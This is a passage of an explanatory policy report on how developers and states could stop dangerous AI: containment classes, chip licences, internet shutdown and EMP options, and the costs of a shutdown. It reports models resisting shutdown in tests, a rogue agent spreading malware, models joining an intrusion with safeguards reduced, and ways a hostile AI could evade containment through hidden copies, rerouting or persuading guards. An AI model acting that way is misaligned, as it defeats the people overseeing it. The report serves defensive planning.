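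Railways also have to consider what passengers will do. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky train pulled the alarm and saw no response, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Customers who get an unexplained error might likewise make things worse, for example by resending a payment instruction that has already gone through. OpenAI tells customers not to retry a blocked task automatically.

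If agents are breaking into another company, stopping them immediately is worth leaving some tasks half-finished. If a developer is withdrawing a model under a legal order and the model is behaving normally, it could refuse new tasks and let current ones reach a safe point, provided the order allows it. A hostile agent could exploit that delay, so developers need both kinds of stop ready.

### Repairing the system without the models

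After the incident, OpenAI's engineers used its models to search the company's critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. They are also building automated tests in which models continually attack the company's defences. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. If it shut down every model at once, it would lose these tools and its staff's coding agents when it most needed to find and fix faults. Engineers could still do the work by hand, but repairs would take longer, which would prolong the shutdown.

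OpenAI reduced this problem by pausing only some jobs and giving priority to safety and alignment work when it moved the paused jobs to more secure environments. A developer could also keep a trusted model on an isolated system for repairs, but it is difficult to choose which model to trust. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tested a model for long tasks before allowing limited internal use, but had to pause access when the model failed in ways the tests had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion while running with reduced safeguards.

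Those safeguards seem to make a large difference. In the same cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A repair model should therefore keep its normal protections. But OpenAI's public products also block potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests, so a fully protected model might refuse to look for the flaws the engineers need to find.

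## How would states stop AI that runs in many places or resists?

A state can most easily stop a dangerous model that runs only in data centres its officials already know about. Officials look up where the chips are, order the operators to stop, and cut the power to any site that refuses. Inspectors then check that the chips are idle and look for signs that somebody has moved a copy of the weights. They have to visit in person even if the electricity company cooperates, because large data centres usually have their own batteries and generators.

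Large data centres are hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of first-draft proposals on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes sites with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, where each chip uses about as much power as an average American home. Such a site needs as much electricity as a small city, gives off heat around the clock and usually depends on overhead power lines, so satellites can spot it in any country. Moving it into a mountain would not help much. The US military complex inside Cheyenne Mountain has diesel generators that could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips, but running them continuously would take roughly one tanker of fuel a day, and a hidden site with 200,000 chips would need about twenty tankers a day.

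These figures describe the sites that train leading models. A single copy of a finished model can run on far less hardware, so satellites would help more with halting new training than with finding a stray copy.

### What has to exist beforehand

The "off switch" that Barnett and Scher propose consists largely of preparations for this easy case. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team rated how close each part was to being usable in 2025. The team saw no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres, or installing controls there, such as kill switches for the chips or limits on the links between them. It judged that gathering AI chips into a few registered sites would take significant effort. It gave its lowest rating, for ideas without a working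 prototype, to controls built into the chips themselves and to monitoring of home computers.

If these ratings are right, a government could build most of an off switch for known data centres with existing technology. It would mainly need legal powers, trained inspectors and good records. The records are the most urgent, because officials would later have to search for every chip sold without one, and the team cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

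An appendix covers emergencies in which the AI has already escaped. Investigators first have to find the hardware it runs on, for example by tracing its internet address or using tools that recognise AI-written text. The authorities also try to slow its spread. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work platforms could check that each customer is a real person, making it harder for the system to rent servers or earn money. Governments could pay experts to find and fix security holes in advance, and campaigns could urge people not to help the system. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have their own circuit breakers.

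Identity checks seem the most practical of these measures, because many companies already know how to do them. But they would not stop an agent that takes over the account of someone who has passed the check.

### Chips that report their location or switch themselves off

The US Congress is close to requiring a basic form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, would make the Commerce Department set up ways to verify where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips as methods. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress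 had not yet voted on it.

Only a signal from the chip would locate it fast enough in an emergency. A chip could report a false position, so a stronger check measures how quickly it responds to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is near the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Both claims could be true, because it is much easier to build a signal that honest customers leave on than one that smugglers cannot disable or fake.

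Existing records have gaps. According to Senator Mike Rounds's office, as quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled transactions of more than $100 million. That buys more than 3,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at about $30,000 each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors in a single case accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth. These quantities may fall short of the 100,000 or more chips needed to train a leading model, but they would be more than enough to run one.

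An expiring operating licence could let officials turn off a chip, which location tracking alone cannot do. The chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer would have to renew every few days or weeks. To shut down a site, officials would stop renewing its licences. This could work even on a smuggled chip in an unknown place, where location tracking can fail if the chip stops reporting, because a chip that lost contact with the issuer would stop working when its licence expired. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar rule for autonomous robots, which would need regular authorisation from a system under human control.

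Licences would have drawbacks. A dangerous system could keep running for a month on a month-long licence, but if licences lasted only an hour, a fault at the issuer could shut down healthy data centres everywhere. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could keep any chip running. Licences also depend on secure hardware that the Technical Governance Team considers far from ready, and they would not affect ordinary chips already in use. The Chip Security Act would only require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

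### Three classes of containment

Once copies of an AI are running outside known sites, the authorities may have to disrupt infrastructure that people also depend on. Gruetzemacher names five things an AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. They are roughly in order of how much losing them would harm people. The framework divides containment into three classes according to how much of this infrastructure the authorities restrict.

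| Class | What the authorities restrict | Examples against a hostile system | Examples against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected machines, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, steps that need human approval |
| 1 | Computing clusters, cloud regions, networks or robots | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computers | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, a planned division of the national network |
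| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

A Class 0 incident can still do a lot of damage. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a rogue agent in a data centre spreads malware that exploits many unknown software flaws. Its operator then notices the agent and ends it, but the malware remains in circulation. The response to the Hugging Face intrusion would also be Class 0, since the two companies restricted only their own systems.

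Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1. A system that has escaped from one data centre has probably reached many other places, so the authorities are unlikely to face one running at just two or three sites. Unless regulation changes a great deal, probably only the developer could stop a hostile system before that jump.

Class 1 works only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities control. A hostile system that had spread across household devices could survive the closure of every large cloud region. The government would then have caused a major disruption without containing the system, so it needs evidence of where the copies are before it escalates.

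Class 2 would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. He generally advises against automating it, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But an attack that made automatic measures necessary might also cut off the leaders who could authorise them, so operators might need standing instructions for when nobody in charge can be reached.

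Gruetzemacher would decide when to escalate by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage the next class of containment would cause. This makes sense for a slow accident, but a system that copies itself could spread too far for any measure to contain before the damage reached that level. Officials would do better to compare the damage from acting with the damage they expect if they wait, although that is harder to estimate.

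### Containing a system, then removing it

Containment stops a system from spreading or acting freely, but the system may still exist and even be running. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second step, threat neutralisation, which removes the danger before the authorities lift the restrictions. If they skip this step, lifting the restrictions may restore the conditions that allowed the incident.

After an accident, making the systems safe to restart can be as simple as disabling the channel the agents used to coordinate. But that channel may be hard to find, so the restart may be slow even in this case. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode", in which engineers can run checks before normal service resumes.

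A hostile system is much harder to remove, because it may have left dormant copies or try to persuade the people guarding it. Finding every copy takes time even when the system isn't hostile, as OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint showed. A government would also have to search computers that belong to millions of people.

The safest option would be to keep the network disconnected or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation. They would be under strong pressure to reconnect, especially if the system showed no sign of activity. Somani and colleagues add that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough against such a system, and that containment may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

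### How much should governments plan for resistance?

Tests have found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Gruetzemacher takes this as evidence that loss of control is already a legitimate concern for policymakers. Thorstad thinks the same tests reveal little about catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the two, arguing that some systems may resist being stopped but that this doesn't mean every capable one will.

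This disagreement matters less for circuit breakers than for plans to fight a hostile system. Circuit breakers are useful against accidents whether or not any model resists, and Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install them now without losing much political support. Plans to fight a hostile system need national-security authorisation and may include measures that harm the public, so the quality of the evidence matters much more.

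Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would be bound by physics, information theory and the limits of computation. Gruetzemacher applies this to power stations, which could have a physical shutdown control that nobody can override through a network, and a restart procedure that needs two people on site. The AI could then restore its electricity only by deceiving or coercing people, which is less certain to work than breaking into a computer. Governments would have to install such controls before an emergency.

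### RAND's last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what could be done if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It covers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and leaves out more limited measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the paper assesses what each would require.

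#### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of software for stopping a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would enter infected systems, find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers, but Vermeer thinks developers could probably give them that ability by the time a rogue AI had it.

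A capable rogue AI could adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out. Their designers could include a kill switch to remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. The vermin would also take processing power from the computers they infected, so a hospital server might stop working even if the rogue AI had never touched it.

The main problem with a hunter AI is controlling it. It may be too weak to win if its developers restrict it heavily, but giving it the same freedom as its target may create a second rogue AI. One advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while its target would have to gather processing power from stolen machines. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they do not quickly cut off what an AI needs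 to keep running.

#### Shutting down the internet

Without the internet, copies of the AI in different places could no longer coordinate or spread easily. But no single switch turns off the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

The first targets routing, the system that directs traffic between networks. If the largest network operators all stopped announcing their routes, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these operators are outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

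Another way is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. This may be more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the thirteen root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI might not be affected, because it could store the numbers and use them directly.

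Governments could also physically disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, too many to disconnect quickly. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would keep working.

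Each method would seriously harm people. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial systems rely on the internet, and the officials trying to find the remaining copies of the AI would too. None of the methods would delete the AI. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial shutdown could still disrupt it, but expects copies to keep spreading.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that causes a voltage surge in wires and electronic parts. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components.

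Data centres might survive the pulse better than the electricity grid. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Only a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. Long power lines are particularly vulnerable, so the attack might stop the AI only by cutting off electricity for everyone.

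Another problem is that this would take many warheads, because each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between detonations for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the detonations would look like the start of a nuclear attack. The AI might also restore itself from backups or control shielded robots, while people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

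Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they would have to damage much of the world's infrastructure without knowing whether the AI would survive.

#### Could the options work together?

Vermeer suggests that governments could start with hunter software, then restrict the internet, and use a pulse only if everything else had failed. Hunter software needs the same networks as the rogue AI, so shutting down the internet first could prevent the software from reaching its target.

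Even together, the measures might not be enough. Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis, and planning with other countries so that each can act quickly within its own territory. RAND has also run an exercise four times in which participants acted as senior US security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

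### Foreign data centres

A government can often see a foreign data centre by satellite, but it has no direct authority over the operator. It can ask the host country to act, and a prior agreement would make the response much faster. If the host refuses, the remaining options resemble the sabotage that MAIM envisages. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a major incident involving widely embedded AI without getting foreign cooperation or violating another state's sovereignty.

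The United States might be able to protect itself by disconnecting from the rest of the internet. Vermeer discusses this as a possible result of controlling the large network operators based in the country. But the AI would continue to run abroad, and any copies already inside the country would remain. American businesses and residents would also lose their ordinary internet connections to other countries.

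Expiring chip licences could in theory extend a government's reach abroad, because a foreign data centre would need licences from an American issuer. That dependence would also give foreign customers a strong reason to buy other chips or remove the licensing lock. The licences could not affect chips that another country designed and made without the system.

### Open-weight models

A state can easily prevent the public release of a model's weights. The Technical Governance Team sees no technological obstacle to such a restriction. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

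Researchers have proposed models that run only on specified hardware, so that a stolen or published copy would be useless elsewhere. They have also proposed models that users cannot retrain for dangerous purposes. The team gave both ideas its lowest readiness rating. Neither would work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A government could still order cloud companies to stop running an open-weight model, which would end most large public services built on it. Finding the copies on private computers would require monitoring people's homes. That would seriously intrude on private life, and the team considers it among the least ready measures.

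Open weights also make it almost impossible to remove a hostile system completely. Even if the authorities deleted every running copy, somebody could restart the model from a saved file. An accident involving many agents might be easier to resolve. If the danger came from how the agents interacted, closing the platform that connected them could end it even though the model remained available.

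## Which services and people would be hit?

The harm a shutdown does depends on what people can still do without the model. An office that began using it last week can go back to its old routine, but after two years that routine may no longer exist.

### How dependence forms

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to draft its replies to claims. In the first month, the claims staff check every draft, and any of them could write the letter from scratch. A year later, nobody has updated the old templates. Two experienced people have left and not been replaced, because the others can handle the work with the model's help, and the new staff have only ever corrected drafts. The insurer would now struggle to answer its customers without the model, although nobody decided to make it dependent.

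The insurer may also have fewer suppliers than it thinks. Its helpdesk, document search and claims tool could come from three vendors that all call the same model. Similarly, companies that used Fable 5 through different cloud platforms all lost it at once in June 2026. A second cloud contract did not protect them because the legal duty to withdraw the model fell on Anthropic, not on the platforms (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

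If a whole society became as dependent on AI as the insurer is, that would be the "slow capture" that Gruetzemacher counts as a loss of control.

### One model, one company or all of them

If the insurer loses one new model, an engineer can switch the claims tool back to the previous version, which the staff already know. Losing every model from that developer is harder to recover from. The insurer then needs a contract with a competitor, approval to send it customers' data, and time to test whether the insurer's instructions still produce acceptable letters with the new model. Thousands of other companies would be doing the same that week, and the competitor might not have enough chips to serve them all.

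If all frontier models stopped, the insurer could use a smaller open-weight model (if the order allowed it) or ask its remaining staff to write letters. The June shutdown tested only the first of these situations, and only for models that were three days old, so it is weak evidence about the other two.

### Which services could carry on?

**Software.** Researchers have measured AI's effect on programming more than on most other work, but their results vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists studies of developers' real output, with results from no effect to 40 per cent more merged pull requests (code changes that a project accepts). In some studies, a large early gain faded within months.

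Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let researchers study the effects of losing it. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), an earlier study of Italian developers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, a finding that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports. But the study covered a short period, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was a chatbot that answered questions about code, while today's agents write and test whole changes themselves.

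A programmer who reviews each change uses AI as an aid, and can switch to another model or write the code by hand if it is shut down. But AI is essential to automated processes in which agents do the work and nobody has kept up with the code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that work stopped mid-task in June at businesses with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in their production workflows.

**Customer service.** Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that companies are building frontier models into digital assistants, search and the tools that help human staff answer questions. Staff can work without a model that only suggests replies, but a service whose model answers customers alone would stop unless the company still employs enough people to take over. The obvious fallback is the telephone, where waits could become very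 long if the company had cut staff as the chatbot took over their work. Willing adds that customers are unlikely to distinguish between the company they contacted and the developer whose model failed.

**Banking.** Banks use machine learning on a large scale to detect fraud, and Woodward and Rogoyski say banks increasingly let AI agents make operational decisions. A shutdown of Claude or ChatGPT would not stop a fraud detector that a bank trained for that one task and runs on its own computers, because the detector doesn't need a frontier model. An agent that investigates the detector's alerts might stop, and then the bank would need people to clear them or would have to delay payments.

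**Hospitals.** Much medical AI is also specialised. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Without the AI, clinics would return to the ordinary method, in which two radiologists read each scan. But a clinic can come to depend on the AI without any change to the software. If it had cut its staff to match the lower workload, it would suddenly face about 79 per cent more reading than before the shutdown.

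Some AI systems are necessary from the day they are introduced. Sánchez describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. If it failed, the clinic would have to find a specialist or postpone the appointments. This system is not a frontier model, so an order against Claude or ChatGPT would not affect it, though a shutdown of networks or cloud regions might.

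Doctors would lose less if a general chatbot disappeared. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors gained little from the model even though it scored 92 per cent on its own. The trial used written cases and an old model. The British MP Alistair Carns said UK hospitals were piloting Fable 5 when it went offline, but a hospital can normally stop a pilot without stopping treatment.

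**Public administration and the armed forces.** Public evidence is thinnest here. Woodward and Rogoyski say that government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, but they give no example of a public service that failed. If a model were shut down, an official who uses it to summarise documents could read them instead, but an office that uses agents to process benefit claims would need trained caseworkers and a way to see which claims the agents had already decided.

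Armed forces can lose access to a model through a dispute as well as an emergency, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic showed. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) recounts that the company had refused to allow use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It adds that a federal judge later ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its directive against the company. A military could protect itself by running a copy of a model on its own servers, but the developer could not then switch off that copy in an emergency.

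**Cyber-defence.** AI helps defenders find vulnerabilities and investigate intrusions, but much of their daily work doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are sorting through logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code, all of which cheaper models can do. Basic precautions still matter most, since the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems.

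Attackers may keep their AI tools during a shutdown. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. A shutdown would end such misuse of Claude, but attackers could switch to an open-weight model. Defenders who obeyed the order might then face attackers with better AI than they have.

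### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

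Other factors might explain the fall in detection. The researchers observed ordinary practice and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference would have raised detection. But Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

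A Norwegian trial resembles a shutdown more closely because it took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a system, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
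|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. The experienced doctors had not improved with the AI, so they had little to lose. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the whole inexperienced group had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill.

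Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a long shutdown, but less so for the first days, when staff would be closest to the situation of the Polish doctors. The Norwegian averages also cover too long a period to show a brief dip.

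Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform in the first minutes after losing AI help. In one experiment, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 and another solved them without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the other group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

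That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment they selected participants with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost as many as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that hints protect skill.

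Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their speed with AI did not reliably predict their speed without it, so managers who judge staff by their assisted output will probably overestimate how much those staff can do in a shutdown. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

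Performance therefore seems likely to drop right after AI is shut down, at least among people who let it do the work. The larger risk may be staff who never learned the task, because they have no old skill to recover. None of these experiments ran long enough to study them.

### People who rely on a chatbot for company or counsel

Some people would lose an AI model they had grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to the older model protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. We can't tell from public complaints how common such attachment is or how long the distress lasts.

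It was also milder than an emergency shutdown, because these users still had a chatbot and the company could reverse its decision. After a company-level shutdown, someone in the middle of a crisis might lose the chatbot they usually confide in, with no date for its return. As an illustration rather than an estimate, if one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users depended on it in this way, that would be 1.2 million people.

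A developer could take two simple steps to help people in distress during a shutdown, though neither would replace the chatbot. It could keep old conversations available, since showing them doesn't require the model to run. It could also use the error message to explain what had happened and give the number of a local crisis line.

### Countries without a say

Most countries depend on models that another government can withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. The June directive initially made no exception for allies. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might turn off overnight.

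As Mishcon de Reya points out, a domestic legal or political dispute in the United States is enough to cause this, even without hostility toward other countries. Foreign customers can't vote out the officials responsible, and they usually have no contractual claim against a developer that obeys a lawful order. Their main protection is that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but that did not stop the government in June.

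Washington can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership. Choosing Chinese models instead carries a similar risk, since Beijing could withhold future ones.

Almost none of these countries could realistically build a frontier model at home. Training costs keep rising, and even national data centres often rely on American partners and chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the cheaper option of running existing models on computers the country controls. They estimate that doing this for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

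The quality of such a fallback depends on the task. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, is a capable general-purpose system, but it was clearly behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. British and American government testers found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so ordinary customers would not get that performance.

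Access to open-weight models is not guaranteed either. According to reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own lawful copies of the weights and the machines to run them. This would work well against a political cut-off, but it would also make a worldwide halt harder to enforce.

### What reduces the harm?

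The usual advice to businesses is to have more than one supplier, but that helps only if the shutdown is limited.

| Preparation | If one company's models stop | If all frontier models stop |
|---|---|---|
| A second developer | Works if the customer has tested the switch and the developer has spare capacity | No help |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Works, often with lower quality | Works unless the order covers it or the power fails |
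| Older software | Handles routine tasks | Handles routine tasks |
| Trained staff and written procedures | Work, but slowly | Work, but slowly |

Each of these can fail if nobody has tried it. Mishcon de Reya suggests that companies ask what would happen to critical work if a model disappeared with 48 hours' notice or less. Less than 48 hours is the better test, since Fable 5's customers had only a few hours. Ordinary continuity plans often assume that the supplier will repair a fault. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these plans did not cover a legal withdrawal, which the supplier cannot fix.

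A company could run a manual drill by switching the model off for a morning to see which work stops. Drills would show what a plan leaves out, such as a password that only the agent uses or a form that nobody remembers how to complete. They might also preserve skill, but none of the experiments above tested that.

Patients examined during a drill without AI might be worse off. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Her own hospital, however, found no benefit from AI in routine use, so its patients would lose nothing in a drill. Hospitals could instead use recorded examinations, at least to practise noticing polyps.

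The largest shutdowns could include networks and electricity, and preparing for them is a task for governments. Gruetzemacher prioritizes food, medicines and power, and warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains. Gas supplies would be especially important in cold countries in winter. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

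He also argues that preparation makes a shutdown more credible. Leaders are more likely to order one in time if they know that people will still have food and heating, and a hostile AI would have less reason to expect leaders to hesitate. The claim about leaders is plausible, though he offers no evidence from past emergencies. The same stores and backup generators would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or storm, so governments have good reason to invest in them even if they doubt the AI scenario.

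### Exemptions for critical users

A government could instead exempt hospitals, power companies and cyber-defenders from a shutdown. The partial return of Mythos 5 in late June was an exemption of this kind, and it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Every exemption weakens the shutdown, because the developer has to keep servers running and accounts open, and an attacker who steals a login from an exempt hospital can use the model too. The effect depends on the reason for the shutdown. If officials fear that members of the public will misuse a jailbreak, letting a few hundred vetted organisations continue adds little risk. A model that is trying to escape, however, is as dangerous at a power company as anywhere else, and there it is already close to essential equipment.

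Exemptions also discourage preparation, because a hospital that expects to keep its model has less reason to pay for a fallback. Many industries will claim to be critical in order to qualify. A safer arrangement would reserve an older, well-tested model for essential services and keep it on separate servers. The authorities could then withdraw the dangerous model from everyone, including those services.

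## How much output, investment and wealth would be lost?

There is no accepted estimate of the cost of shutting down all frontier AI. The nearest published figure is $16.7 trillion, from an appendix in which Stix and colleagues estimate the costs of scenarios from the literature. The figure is for a story by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which AI systems have taken over so much production that even an orderly shutdown brings decades of hardship and possibly famine. Stix and colleagues assumed a slump as deep as the first three years of the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15 per cent, and applied that percentage to 2025 world output of $111.3 trillion. They call the result extremely conservative because the story lasts for decades.

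For a shutdown today, the figure is more likely to be far too high, because the 15 per cent is an assumption about an economy that runs on AI and the calculation does not account for current AI use. Estimates by analogy also vary enormously depending on the analogy chosen. The same appendix estimates the cost of a scenario in which a security AI paralyses American hospitals and ports and officials struggle to take it offline. Scaling up the damage from Hurricane Sandy to the whole country gives $1.28 trillion, while scaling up the damage from Hurricane Maria gives $25.4 trillion.

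An estimate built up from present use of AI is more informative. Its inputs are rough, but readers can replace any they disagree with.

### What customers pay

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue was about $293 million a day, equivalent to $107 billion a year. This total is approximate because the two companies calculate revenue differently and OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed person rather than published accounts. It excludes Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

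A later figure for OpenAI changes the total only a little. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, or $137 million a day. The two companies' combined revenue would then be about $320 million a day if Anthropic's sales had not grown since September.

Any estimate of these losses goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026). That is less than $13 million a day, compared with about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

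A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what a shutdown would cost society, because customers who lose a model also stop paying for it. Society loses the value of the work the model would have done, minus the resources it would have used. A short shutdown would save few resources, since a data centre's chips and buildings cost the same when idle and only the electricity bill falls.

Revenue gives a rough lower limit for the value of the work, because a business doesn't normally keep paying more for something than it is worth to the business. Some customers are still experimenting, however, and may be paying more than the work is worth to them.

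### An estimate of the lost work

The value of the lost work can be written as a product:

**lost work = users × hours saved per working day × value of an hour × share lost for good × working days**

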